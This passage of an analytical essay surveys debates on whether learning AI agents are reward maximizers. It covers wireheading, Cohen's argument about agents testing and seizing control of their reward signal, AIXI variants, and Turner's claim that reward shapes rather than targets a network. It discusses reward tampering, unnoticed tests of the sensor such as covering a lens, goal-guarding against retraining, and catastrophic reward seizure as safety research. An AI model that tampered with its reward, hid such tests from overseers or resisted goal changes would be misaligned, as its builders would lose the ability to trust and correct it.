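Here u′ is the rule that generates the undistorted reward, and d is how the delusion changes that reward before it reaches the agent. If the agent has rigged the sensor to always report 1, d turns every number into 1 and the state gets the highest possible score. For the diamond robot, let u′ be the number of diamonds in the tray divided by 10.

| What the utility function scores | 8 diamonds, counter working | No diamonds, counter jammed at 1 |
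|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the tray, divided by 10 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The number that the counter sends | 0.8 | 1 |

The goals in both rows are about the state of the workshop, since the counter is as much a part of the workshop as the tray is. An agent of the second kind is a reward maximizer whose designers wrote its goal as one about the world. The distinction between goals about the world and goals about inputs is therefore less sharp than it seems. The important questions for the builders are which part of the world the goal is about and whether the agent can change that part without making diamonds.

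Everitt and Hutter report in a footnote that Hibbard answered them privately, saying his functions were "different in spirit" from theirs, but they thought a similar argument against wireheading applied to both kinds of function. They don't give his reasons. His reasoning may have been that his designers describe an object they care about, and nobody who cared about diamonds would deliberately describe the counter's output. But the two-step definition doesn't rule out that description, and a badly matched description could refer to the counter unintentionally.

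Giving an agent a goal about the world may not be enough if the goal depends on what people value. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard discusses a machine that learns human values and then changes the humans, which he calls corrupting the reward generator. He proposes that the agent judge outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it couldn't raise its score just by making future people easier to please.

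### A goal that arrives only as reward

Reward appeals to designers because they don't have to describe the goal, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). An agent that knows its goal in advance is limited to that goal, whereas one that receives rewards can be told about any goal. It then simply tries to maximize reward, "so in a sense its goal is fixed", but it still has to learn what the reward is for.

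Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that the agent can never learn this with certainty. Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. After a while, the agent has two possible explanations of its rewards. They could match the number on the box or the number the camera reads. In the workshop, the two explanations are "reward comes from diamonds" and "reward comes from the counter's signal".

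A robot can't learn which explanation is right by working honestly. By Bayes' rule, the odds after an observation are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under the first explanation to its probability under the second. Both explanations predict a point for every diamond, so this ratio is always 1. A robot that starts out thinking the diamond explanation is nine times as likely as the signal explanation will still think so after a million diamonds.

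An experiment could refute the first explanation. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that the agent could put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It would then receive the number on the paper, not the number on the box. No experiment could refute the second explanation, because any number the agent receives has by definition come through the camera.

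The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen goes through in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming conviction that the reward comes from the intended source.
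4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat a weaker opponent at any game that it is possible to win.

The first is plausible for a machine that has to handle unfamiliar tasks. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of new video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to work out early on what earns points in each game. A program trained for one narrow task may instead develop habits that work without such reasoning, and Cohen accepts that the argument wouldn't apply to it.

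A calculation shows how the next three depend on one another. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the signal explanation and n the number of steps it has left, and suppose honest work yields 0.5 per step. The robot can spend one step tripping the counter by hand. If the signal is what counts, the robot gets 1 on that step and on every later one. If not, the robot gets 0 for that step and goes back to work.

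Value of testing: p × n + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (n − 1)

Value of not testing: 0.5 × n

Testing is worth more when p > 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of steps left. With 5 steps left, p has to exceed 1/6, or about 17%, but with 999 steps left it only has to exceed 0.1%. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs very little initial doubt to make testing worthwhile, while one that cares only about its next few rewards may never test. Cohen agrees that his argument fails for sufficiently short-sighted agents.

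He thinks it also fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than "I am in a computer on Earth that sends me a number when it judges that I have won", and it is hard to see how moving pawns could test which is true. But the diamond robot already has to model the workshop, so adding the counter makes its model only slightly more complex. If the signal explanation takes 7 more bits to write than the diamond explanation, AIXI's weighting makes it 128 times less likely, and the robot will test the signal explanation if more than 128 steps remain.

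The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the robot loses only one step when a test fails. If the builders would scrap any robot they caught at the counter, it could lose every remaining reward by testing. The fourth assumption then holds only if there is a test that nobody notices or minds, such as briefly covering a lens. A clever agent could probably find one, but that depends on how closely people are watching.

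The second assumption is also avoidable. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates it, though he doubts ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce such an agent by accident.

One of his interviewers suggested showing the agent some false readings during training and marking them as false, perhaps with a button. Cohen answered that the signal explanation would still work with a small amendment, to "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button". But the amendment makes the explanation longer, and in the calculation above, each extra bit roughly doubles the number of remaining steps the robot needs before a test is worthwhile. Cohen would like someone to study whether measures like this could make the explanation too complex for an agent to consider.

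The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent will come to pursue the signal. The fifth and sixth are meant to show that this would be catastrophic, because the agent would use all available energy to protect its camera and leave none for people. The sixth adds little, since it is only the assumption that the stronger player wins when winning is possible. The case for catastrophe therefore depends mostly on the fifth, and whether that holds depends on what the agent can do. A robot that can only operate a press has no route to lasting control, but a system that can persuade people to act for it might have one. When an interviewer objected that powerful groups have tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it is hard.

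All of this concerns an agent that treats the reward it receives as defining its goal. If Hibbard's agent tripped the counter, it would learn how the counter works but nothing about its goal. A value learner, which treats experience as evidence about its utility function, is an intermediate case. Everitt and Hutter note that a utility function that scores the received reward is consistent with every reward the agent gets, genuine or not. If that function is among the candidates, the evidence can never rule it out, although the designers can give it very little initial weight.

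Cohen also says that "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same thing if the agent is convinced. That is true of its behavior, but only while it stays convinced. An agent that wants diamonds for their own sake can learn how the counter works and still want diamonds. Alex Turner addressed a separate question in the same year, arguing that training by reward generally doesn't produce an agent that treats reward as an authority.

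### Universal agents with other goals

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, so one response is to change the definition. In the post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (December 2012), Alex Mennen objects that AIXI can optimize only the input it receives. To fix this, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions* replaces the total reward in Hutter's formula with U(q, actions). This function scores the program q that might be generating the agent's world, together with everything the agent does in it.

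The change lets the agent distinguish situations that look the same. Suppose two programs both predict exactly what the robot's camera has shown. In the 10-bit program, the tray is full of diamonds, and in the 12-bit program, there is a photograph in front of the lens. The shorter program has four times the weight, so if U gives 1 to the diamonds and 0 to the photograph, the expected utility is 0.8. A function that scored only the images would give both cases the same score.

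According to the post, an agent like this is in no danger of wireheading, and U only has to determine what happens in the program and how desirable it is. Everitt and Hutter's counterexample applies here too, because U could score the counter that the program simulates. Even a U designed with good intentions would have to recognize diamonds in any program. This is a harder form of Hibbard's matching problem, since two programs can describe the same workshop in completely different ways.

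In their December 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter cite Cohen and colleagues' argument as a reason to want universal agents whose final goals a designer can choose. But the utility functions in the paper still score histories of actions and observations, not the programs that generate the observations. A designer can therefore specify a goal other than reward, but the agent may still fake the observations that would indicate success.

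Some of the hypotheses AIXI considers stop making predictions partway through a history. Wyeth and Hutter's work also shows that the designer must choose how to interpret this, a choice that using reward had obscured. The missing predictions can be treated as a chance that the agent dies, in which case the designer has to specify how good a life of that length is. They can also be treated as ignorance about what comes next, in which case Wyeth and Hutter have the agent assume the worst continuation.

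When the agent maximizes total reward and rewards can be as low as 0, the two readings agree, because receiving nothing more is the worst possible outcome. They differ in the earlier example, where a dangerous action gives twice the reward of a safe one but may kill the agent. If a gap in prediction means death, the agent chooses the safe action, as before. If the gap means ignorance, and the safe action's reward of 1 is the lowest possible, the agent assumes it will receive at least 1 at every step. Always taking the dangerous action is then worth 1 + 1/3 = 4/3 instead of 2/3, so the agent prefers it to the safe action, which is worth 1. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these gaps in prediction correspond to real chances of death.

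Agents of this family are also poorly suited to reasoning about a world that contains them and their counter. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that the failures of this kind commonly attributed to AIXI really occur. They focused on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

In a discussion of *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth calls AIXI's pursuit of reward a product of its time, not a fundamental feature. The mathematics supports this view, since the way AIXI learns doesn't require its goal to be reward. But he adds that choosing a utility function that matches human values is roughly equivalent to the alignment problem.

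## How each side read the results

Dewey went to the 2011 conference hoping to persuade people building general AI to look for an alternative to reinforcement learning. He reported that most of the people he talked to understood the basic argument that powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly, but almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or that anyone could solve it. Some told him that they didn't care what such machines did and only wanted to solve the riddle of intelligence. Others asked why anyone would want to control a machine instead of letting it do what it wanted. Only one of the common replies he listed was about how the machines work. Some builders said that their system had many reward signals, such as hunger, boredom and loneliness.

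That reply is weaker than it seems, because the number of signals matters less than what the machine does with them. Suppose the diamond robot has one gauge for diamonds, one for battery charge and one for wear on its arms. If its program adds up the readings and picks the action with the highest expected total, it is an ordinary reward maximizer with three gauges to seize instead of one. If nothing combines the readings, and each gauge drives its own habits, the results about reward maximizers don't apply to the robot.

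### Two footnotes

Muehlhauser and Helm, who were among those issuing the warnings, cited the papers in 2012 in the footnote that sets reinforcement learners aside. They granted that such an agent has only one goal, expected reward, but did not use the papers against the builders as proof that a learning machine has a fixed goal. They had in mind a machine with "a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs", and cited Dewey and Hibbard for the idea.

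Muehlhauser and Helm's other footnote on the matter is about how to define intelligence. Shane Legg had formally defined it as expected performance across all kinds of reinforcement learning problems. They wanted a measure that also covers goals about states of affairs. They say that Dewey, as well as Ring and Orseau, had argued that reinforcement learners cannot have such goals.

The citations support the claim only loosely, since a photograph of diamonds might satisfy one of Dewey's utility functions. Hibbard's utility functions are closer to what Muehlhauser and Helm wanted. "Impossible" also applies only to final goals, since a reward maximizer can pursue diamonds as long as they bring it reward.

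Their chapter includes a case in which the two kinds of goal look alike. Suppose someone writes a utility function that values pleasure and defines pleasure as anything that works as a reward signal in a brain or a computer. A machine with this function might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each running its reward signal as high as it will go. The function values reward signals out in the world and gives no special weight to the machine receiving reward itself. The harm comes from a bad definition, which is the kind of failure the chapter is about. A reward learner would go wrong differently, because nobody gives it a definition.

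### Can a reward learner take a human-friendly goal?

Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued about this from April to July 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard thought that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser agreed, but answered that ability does not imply motivation. Someone would have to turn "learn human values and maximize that" into a utility function and then build an AI that could act on it, which he thought was most of the difficulty. He wrote on 16 April that a reinforcement learner isn't even capable of taking a goal like that.

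Hibbard replied on 20 April that Muehlhauser had himself called AIXI an important milestone, and that AIXI is a reinforcement learner. He attributed the problems found by Dewey and by Ring and Orseau to the usual practice of limiting reinforcement learning to rewards that the environment sends to the agent. He didn't think real agents work out their utility that way, and he said designers could avoid the problems by dropping the restriction.

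Muehlhauser answered the same day that he wasn't disparaging reinforcement learners, only saying that they can't take human-friendly goals. He quoted Dewey in support and added that he was using the term in its traditional, narrower sense.

Hibbard and Muehlhauser hardly disagreed about the papers. Hibbard had admitted that he informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that maximizes a discounted sum of future utility. His own model-based agent, which can have diamonds as its goal, is a reinforcement learner in that broad sense but not in Muehlhauser's. Hibbard was right that dropping the restriction to a reward signal makes a solution possible, but it doesn't guarantee one, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent receives no reward and still uses the delusion box.

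Most of their remaining disagreement was about utility functions built from human values, not about reward. Hibbard argued that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible score, so a utility function built from people's values in any of a range of ways would do the same. Muehlhauser objected that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some would accept extinction as a way to end suffering. The designers would also have to decide what counts as a human, for instance whether an uploaded mind does. Hibbard weakened his claim to say that extinction would get *nearly* the lowest score. In June, Muehlhauser said that all the problems of specification would remain even if someone built an AI with preferences over states of affairs instead of reward. He thought the papers ruled out one kind of machine as a basis for a safe AI, but that the harder work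 on the other kinds remained to be done.

Some readers of Dewey's paper were more interested in his proposed design than in his warning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, cites the paper as a suggestion for agents that learn moral facts the way they learn other facts. He says such an agent can be modeled as a single agent that keeps updating a probability distribution over values, or as a series of agents, each using new information to choose the next one's values. Whether the goal is fixed depends on which model one uses. The single agent can keep one rule for weighing evidence about values throughout its life, while each agent in the series may have a new goal.

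### Goertzel's charge

Critics read the warnings differently. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky see intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers". He accused them of mistaking the dangers of one approach to AI for dangers of AI in general.

This mostly misdescribes his opponents. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, a talk on why alignment is hard, explains why the institute prefers to discuss advanced agents in terms of utility functions rather than Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns how much reward to expect from each action. Like Omohundro, the speaker argues that an agent advanced enough to avoid the losses that come from circular preferences will behave as if it had a utility function, though that function need not be about reward.

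Bostrom had also treated value learning as a separate proposal from reinforcement learning, which he considered dangerous, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on his book. If an AI's owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly", a reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word as often as possible, while a value learner would treat the word as a clue to what it should value.

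Goertzel's own examples also count against him. He quotes five goals from Bostrom that a machine might fulfil in a way nobody wanted. One is to maximize future reward, which the machine does by clamping its reward signal at the maximum. The other four are instructions such as "Make us smile", which the machine obeys by paralyzing people's faces into a grin. Goertzel then treats reward and utility functions as the same thing when he says that researchers who aren't fond of reinforcement learning may see this as a problem only for machines with explicit utility functions.

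Goertzel's complaint is much stronger if one reads "reward" as "utility". As he describes it, Yudkowsky's ideal machine always takes the action that best serves its utility function, given the information it has. Goertzel objects that such a machine could never develop as a child does. A growing child gets better at getting what it wants, but it also becomes interested in fundamentally different things. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's idea of "open-ended intelligence", which is not directed at any goal given in advance. On this view, goals and utility functions are sometimes useful for describing part of what some intelligent systems do. Goertzel compares fitting a utility function to every system with adding epicycles to Ptolemy's astronomy.

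He applies the idea to OpenCog, his own project. OpenCog has formally stated goals, and he calls it far more goal-driven than any human. But he says the goals only guide it. Other processes that serve no goal can influence how it redefines its goals, so the goals its programmers gave it may only get it started. He had tentatively reached this general view in 2012. His account of OpenCog is still a prediction about what the design would do in a complicated world.

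Goertzel also argues from competition. Suppose system A can build any successor, while system B can build only successors that keep its utility function. A has more options, so he expects systems like A to win a struggle for power. But extra options help only a system that has a standard for choosing among them. Goertzel supplies one when he says that the winners would be "simply concerned with creating the most powerful successor systems". A successor that lost this concern would presumably do worse in later competition. If the argument works, we should expect one aim to last through many generations of machines, even though nobody will have written it down.

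### Loosemore's doubts about a mind run by reward

Loosemore agreed that a crude reinforcement learner might tamper with its reward, but denied that anyone could make such a learner intelligent. His essay *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* accepts that reinforcement learning works in small circuits with a clear reward, but argues against the idea that a reward signal could govern a whole mind.

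He starts with the behaviorist psychologists of the 1930s. In their account, a rat presses a lever by chance and gets food, which strengthens the connection between the two and makes the rat more likely to press again. The rat doesn't have to plan or understand anything. But a student who spends years at college in poverty and then gets a good job can't have learned from repeated experience that college leads to one. To explain such cases, behaviorists kept adding to the basic mechanism, until the additions explained the behavior by themselves and psychologists saw no reason to go on mentioning reinforcement.

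He also claimed that reinforcement learning needs exponentially more computing power as tasks get harder. He wrote that a hobbyist's circuit board is enough to learn to balance a stick, but that learning to cook a meal would take all the computing power in the local galactic cluster. This forecast has failed, since companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that can do a day's work on a piece of software. His point about machinery has held up better, because those models first learn from enormous amounts of text, and reward accounts for only part of what they can do.

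Several readers objected that Loosemore was attacking an outdated meaning of "reinforcement learning". In the standard textbook, reinforcement learning is a type of problem, and any method that solves it counts, including one that models the world and plans ahead. Loosemore answered that modeling and planning were the extra machinery he had already described. He asked why a single number should decide between plans that thousands of components had cooperated to produce. He added that a system which took account of rewards "in a flexible and subtle way" would not do anything as idiotic as tampering with its sensors, because its designers could easily build in checks.

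The delusion box is a good answer to this last claim. Unlike the rat, AIXI models its world and plans to the end of its life. Ring and Orseau's argument is about such agents. As long as expected reward determines the final choice, better reasoning only helps the agent find the box. Loosemore can deny that a single number would determine the final choice, but he can't rely on the agent being too clever to tamper.

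Loosemore's own example shows the difficulty. A teenager who has to take out the trash could redefine "trash" as whatever is in the bedroom wastebasket. Loosemore says that anyone smart enough to be worth talking to eventually stops playing such tricks because they realize the tricks will end badly. But that means the teenager stops because of the consequences. A robot that leaves the counter alone because its builders would scrap it is reasoning in the same way, and it might reach for the counter after they had gone home.

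One reader asked who actually assumed that dangerous AIs would be reinforcement learners. He had checked MIRI's mission statement, its technical agenda and every index entry for reinforcement learning in Bostrom's book, and had found only the suggestion that it might be one part of how an AI works. Loosemore replied that people make the assumption in conversation. When he proposed an easy fix, a top-level goal limiting how far the machine may pursue instrumental goals such as gaining power, they would say that the machine had developed by reinforcement learning, so no programmer could have written such a goal. He named Dewey as someone who did this around the time of a 2014 symposium. This account relies on Loosemore's memory, and another reader doubted that the fix was easy, asking whether a chess program with such a limit could use its queen. But if people did argue this way, they were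 assuming that the dangerous machines would be reward learners, and they needed to give reasons for it.

### The reply in three premises

The reply that the papers seem to offer against the builders is easier to judge when its steps are separate:

1. A learning AGI (artificial general intelligence) will be a reward maximizer.
2. A reward maximizer ranks all possible futures by expected reward.
3. That ranking is one unchanging final goal.
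4. Therefore, a learning AGI has a fixed goal.

The second premise is secure because it follows from the definition of a reward maximizer, and the papers show what it implies when the agent can influence its own reward. The ranking covers futures unlike any the agent has encountered. A diamond robot that has never seen a sapphire already prefers 20 points for sapphires to 10 points for diamonds. It is indifferent between two futures with 10 points each, even if the tray is full in one and empty in the other.

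The third premise is true in some senses and false in others. A taxi driver who cares only about the total on the meter might go to the airport in the morning and a hospital in the afternoon, because that is where the passengers want to go. The driver wants the same thing all day, even though the destination keeps changing. A builder who says that a learning machine's goals will change may be thinking of something like the destinations, while someone who disagrees may be thinking of something like the total on the meter.

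Like the driver, AIXI has a single goal that never changes. Saying that it behaves as if it had that goal isn't empty, because its definition fixes the scoring rule before it acts. Ring and Orseau's own agent fits a little less well, since its horizon moves. But AIXI's goal concerns only the reward input, just as the driver cares only about the meter reading and would be happy to park and rig the meter. The goal also doesn't have to be a distinct part of a real machine, because a machine could make the same choices without any component that corresponds to the formula's reward term.

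The warnings also depend on the machine protecting its goal, and having a constant goal doesn't guarantee that it will. Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent refuses to rewrite its goal if it foresees the effects of doing so and judges them by its current goal. Neither condition appears in the third premise.

The first premise is an assumption that neither paper argues for, and Dewey states his conclusion only for machines "based on reinforcement learning". Both papers also contain counterexamples. Dewey's value learner and Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent learn as much as any reward maximizer, but neither maximizes reward. Their inventors recommended them as alternatives to reward maximizers.

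The argument works only if "reward" keeps its narrow sense throughout, and in that sense the first premise may well be false. Hibbard's broad sense, which covers whatever a machine's utility function returns, would rescue the premise. Since one can write a utility function for any computable behavior, every learning machine would then count as a reward maximizer. But somebody could then have made up the ranking in the third premise afterwards to fit whatever the machine did, and calling that ranking a fixed goal would predict nothing.

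Even a machine that learns from reward may not have reward as a fixed goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) summarizes the researcher Kaj Sotala's account of human values, in which people learn to enjoy states that seem likely to lead to reward and, over their lives, come to value those states for their own sake. A girl who first practiced the piano for praise may end up playing when nobody is listening. Sotala also expects people's preferences to change as they find new ways to get reward. A machine that learned this way could have several final goals, these could change, and reward might not be among them. Sotala was modeling people, so his account shows only that learning from reward differs from pursuing it.

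### What a critic can still hold

Wang doesn't have to change his position, because he had already advised against building general AI on reinforcement learning. Goertzel can still say that goals only guide OpenCog and that the dangers of reward maximizers are specific to them. Muehlhauser and Helm more or less agree with the second point in a footnote. Loosemore can still hold that many weak constraints could govern a mind without any single number, though he would have to show that such a mind works.

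Builders who rely on reinforcement learning are in a weaker position. If their machine chooses its actions for the reward it expects, they can't say that learning will leave it without a fixed goal, or that rewarding it for acting on their values will make it share them. For example, rewarding the robot for being careful around people teaches it that being careful leads to reward.

Curt Welch accepted nearly all of this when he criticized Dewey's draft in April 2011. He believed that people are also reinforcement learning machines that learn all their behavior and beliefs as ways of maximizing an internal reward. He expected an arms race between growing intelligence and the workarounds that prevent wireheading, and thought machines would stop getting smarter if the workarounds stopped improving. He suggested putting sensors in people's brains and broadcasting their reward signals to robots,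 which would then try to keep the signals high, but he immediately saw that the robots could block or fake the signals.

A builder could instead answer that the machine learned from reward but doesn't pursue it, so the results about reward maximizers wouldn't apply. But the builder would then have to find out what the machine does pursue, and couldn't learn this by looking at the reward.

### What the warnings have to change

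Muehlhauser used the Golem Genie again in his dialogue with Hibbard, this time asking the reader to give it a utility function. Unlike the genie, a reward learner is given no text to take literally. The diamond robot's builders could agree on a perfect definition of "diamond" and still end up with a robot that tries to hold down the counter. If the first general AIs are likely to be reward learners, an argument about how hard it is to write down human values doesn't describe how they would go wrong.

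Muehlhauser had begun to restate the argument by 20 April 2012, when he told Hibbard that AI will be disastrous by default because nobody can build a friendly one from a reinforcement learner or any other existing design. This is hard to reconcile with the footnote where he and Helm wrote that reinforcement learners may never become superintelligent because they don't model themselves. Learners that never become superintelligent are unlikely to cause the disaster. If he answered that builders will give them a model of themselves and keep the reward, reward learners would be a central case that he couldn't set aside in a footnote.

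Cohen's argument about agents that test where their reward comes from is one way to restate the warning for reward learners. A reader of Loosemore's essay made a broader claim, that every way of giving a machine preferences can go wrong in its own way. A utility maximizer might write ever larger numbers into the memory location that stores its utility. A machine run by a congress of voting subagents might keep creating new voters who are delighted with the plan to create more. Loosemore replied that lessons from a design that can't scale won't transfer to one that can. Another reader pointed out that nobody can build a universal Turing machine or a Carnot engine either, but both are worth studying. The congress is a weaker example than it looks, for the reason Dewey gave Welch. Members who judge the plan by what they want now have no reason to vote for it.

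Another version doesn't assume that the machine wants reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* (2022) points out that people who reward a machine for winning at chess have no idea what it is learning. It might be learning to make them want to press the reward button, or to like chessboards with more white pieces than black. Evolution favored people who had many children, but people acquired a desire for sex, which they kept when birth control separated sex from having children. In this version, nobody knows the machine's goal in advance, and reward is only one possibility.

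## The claim that reward shapes a trained agent without becoming its goal

The results about universal agents assume an agent that already chooses actions for the reward it expects. A company training a neural network instead starts with a large set of adjustable numbers and uses reward to change them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), Alex Turner argued that this process doesn't generally produce a reward maximizer.

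Turner predicts that networks trained by reward won't come to value the reward signal mainly and for its own sake. He also says that reward is a cause of changes in the network, not a kind of utility function, which scores outcomes. He writes that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the network, and those patterns may have nothing to do with reward.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. The diamond robot would qualify if it preferred an empty tray and a high score to a full tray and no score. The definition is about choices, so the robot could meet it without containing any part that represents reward.

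### What training selects for and what the system pursues

Three years earlier, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had separated what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched through possible shapes for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. The paper calls a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

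A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of the network. Hubinger and colleagues call its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The trained network may or may not be an optimizer itself. If it is, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever objective the training procedure found that performed well.

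Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in its training mazes are red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things will both get full reward, so training doesn't favor either one. They would behave differently in a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. An agent whose goal was the reward itself would also have gotten full reward in training, though Hubinger and colleagues don't discuss that possibility in this example.

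After training, the network's actions depend on its parameters and no longer on the base objective. If the diamond robot's program didn't take the score as an input, its builders could unplug the counter without changing the robot's behavior.

### A single update

Turner's argument depends on how reward changes a network. He later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without building a model of the world to plan with. Developers use variants of these methods to train language models.

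Suppose the diamond robot can run its press or polish its casing, and stores one number for each action, θ₁ for the press and θ₂ for polishing. It turns these into probabilities like this:

P(press) = e^θ₁ / (e^θ₁ + e^θ₂)

Both numbers start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The robot happens to run the press and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the update works as follows:

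1. For the action the robot tried, add reward × (1 − its probability). θ₁ becomes 0 + 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
2. For the other action, subtract reward × its probability. θ₂ becomes 0 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. Recalculate. P(press) = 1.649 / (1.649 + 0.607) = 0.73.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* derives the rule behind these steps. A second rewarded run of the press would raise the probability to 0.82. If the press had earned a reward of 0, the probability would not have changed.

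Reward appears only as a multiplier in the update. The robot doesn't predict reward or compare it with anything when it acts, because its next choice depends only on θ₁ and θ₂.

Suppose the robot has a third action, holding down the trigger on the counter, which would bring 1,000 points. The probability of this action is 1%, and the other two share the rest equally. After the robot runs the press once and is rewarded, the probability of holding down the trigger falls to about 0.9%. The 1,000 points make no difference because the robot has never received them. A reward maximizer that knew how the counter worked would hold down the trigger on the first step.

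This protection can be fragile. If the robot tries the trigger even once, the multiplier is 1,000, and the rule above makes seizing the counter practically certain from then on. If the chance of a try stays at 1% per step, the robot has a 63% chance of trying at least once in 100 steps. Some methods, including the popular PPO, limit how far one update can move a probability, but repeated tries would have the same effect.

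The argument is therefore more reassuring when the trick is harder to find by accident. In a later discussion, Turner imagined a program for the game StarCraft that would get an enormous reward from a glitch if it performed exactly the right 300 actions in a row. With ten options at each step, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible sequences, and training would never come across the right one. The robot could much more easily find a counter within reach of its arm.

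A real network also uses the same parameters in many situations, rather than storing a separate number for each action, so rewarding one action can make similar ones more likely. A robot trained to press levers might press the counter's trigger on first seeing it. Training never directly reinforces an untried action, but it can still make that action more likely.

### Why the robot might leave the counter alone

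Turner also considers an agent that knows it could trigger its own reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in the can, and each press triggers an update to the AI's network. The network is processing information about trash when the AI earns these rewards, so the updates strengthen trash-related patterns. Later, the AI learns what the button does. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again, but Turner asks why the AI would want that, since no update has strengthened a desire for updates.

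Turner adds that an AI that cares about clearing trash would have a reason not to press the button, because it would foresee becoming an AI that presses buttons and leaves the trash on the floor. This is essentially Omohundro's argument about the robot that refuses to start wanting sapphires, and both arguments work only for an agent that foresees the change and judges it by its present goal. Turner's case against wireheading therefore relies partly on the kind of goal-guarding that Omohundro warned about.

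An AI can therefore be dangerous without caring about reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, said the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change its values. An early version of the robot, which acts from habit without foresight, would have no such reason to leave the counter alone. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can understand what pressing it would do.

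Turner does describe a way for reward to become the goal. When someone eats a pizza, the taste sets off a reward signal in the brain that strengthens the thoughts that led them to eat it. If those thoughts were "the shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends", they become more inclined to go to nearby shops and see friends. But if the thought was "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", they become more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner thinks most people value reward a little, and he expected trained agents to be similar.

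Much therefore depends on whether a network is thinking about reward when it receives some. In 2022, Turner saw no more reason to expect this of a network early in its training than to expect it to think about the color of the walls. In 2025 he added that he hadn't understood how language models would differ. They learn from huge amounts of text before reward training begins, so they can have thoughts about reward from the start of that training, and he granted that training on human feedback may well reinforce such thoughts. This is a large concession, because it means his argument about early training doesn't apply to the systems that now matter most. He says the question has to be settled by evidence.

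Turner's claim seems to contradict textbook theorems, which state that certain learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward. He answers that if such theorems applied to people, learning could force anyone to become a drug addict. The high reward from drugs on the other side of the world would raise the person's estimated value of each step leading to them, starting from the last, until the person set off to find some. The theorems require the learner to explore far more thoroughly than is possible in the real world, where an AI that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

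### Reward as a cause instead of a score

Doubling every reward illustrates Turner's claim that reward isn't a utility function. The preferences the rewards express stay the same, but training changes the robot's behavior more. If the robot's first run of the press had earned 2 instead of 1, the probability of running it again would have risen from 0.50 to 0.88 instead of to 0.73.

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the preferences either. Suppose we add 10, so the press earns 11 and polishing earns 10. If the robot happens to polish first, the multiplier is 10 and the robot becomes almost certain to keep polishing, even though the press earns more. Over many small updates the extra 10 cancels out on average, and trainers usually subtract an average reward to reduce the problem. Still, the size of a reward affects the network in ways that have no counterpart in a utility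 function.

Trainers already reward things they don't value for their own sake. For example, they may give an agent learning a maze points for getting closer to the door, even though they only care whether it gets there. Turner considers this practice, known as reward shaping, the most prominent counterexample to the idea that reward encodes what designers ultimately want.

This is consistent with the theorems on which goals a designer can express as reward. Those theorems relate a reward function to a set of preferences, and Turner claims that a network trained with the function may not end up with those preferences. He overstated the point in 2022, when he concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". In a later version he says only that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained AI's values. The later wording is better because policy-gradient training does push the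 network toward higher expected reward, which makes reward a target of the training procedure in an ordinary sense. One reader suggested asking separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the trained policy optimizes, because "the RL agent" can mean either.

### Which machines the claim covers

Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward. His rule is that a system optimizes reward if it chooses its actions mainly through an explicit search for reward, and AIXI is defined as such a search. But he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit, so he considers its behavior irrelevant to the safety of real systems. Ring and Orseau's conclusion about the delusion box and Turner's prediction are therefore about different kinds of system, and both can be true. The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne is also compatible with Turner's prediction, because it assumes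 an agent that plans and forms hypotheses about its reward.

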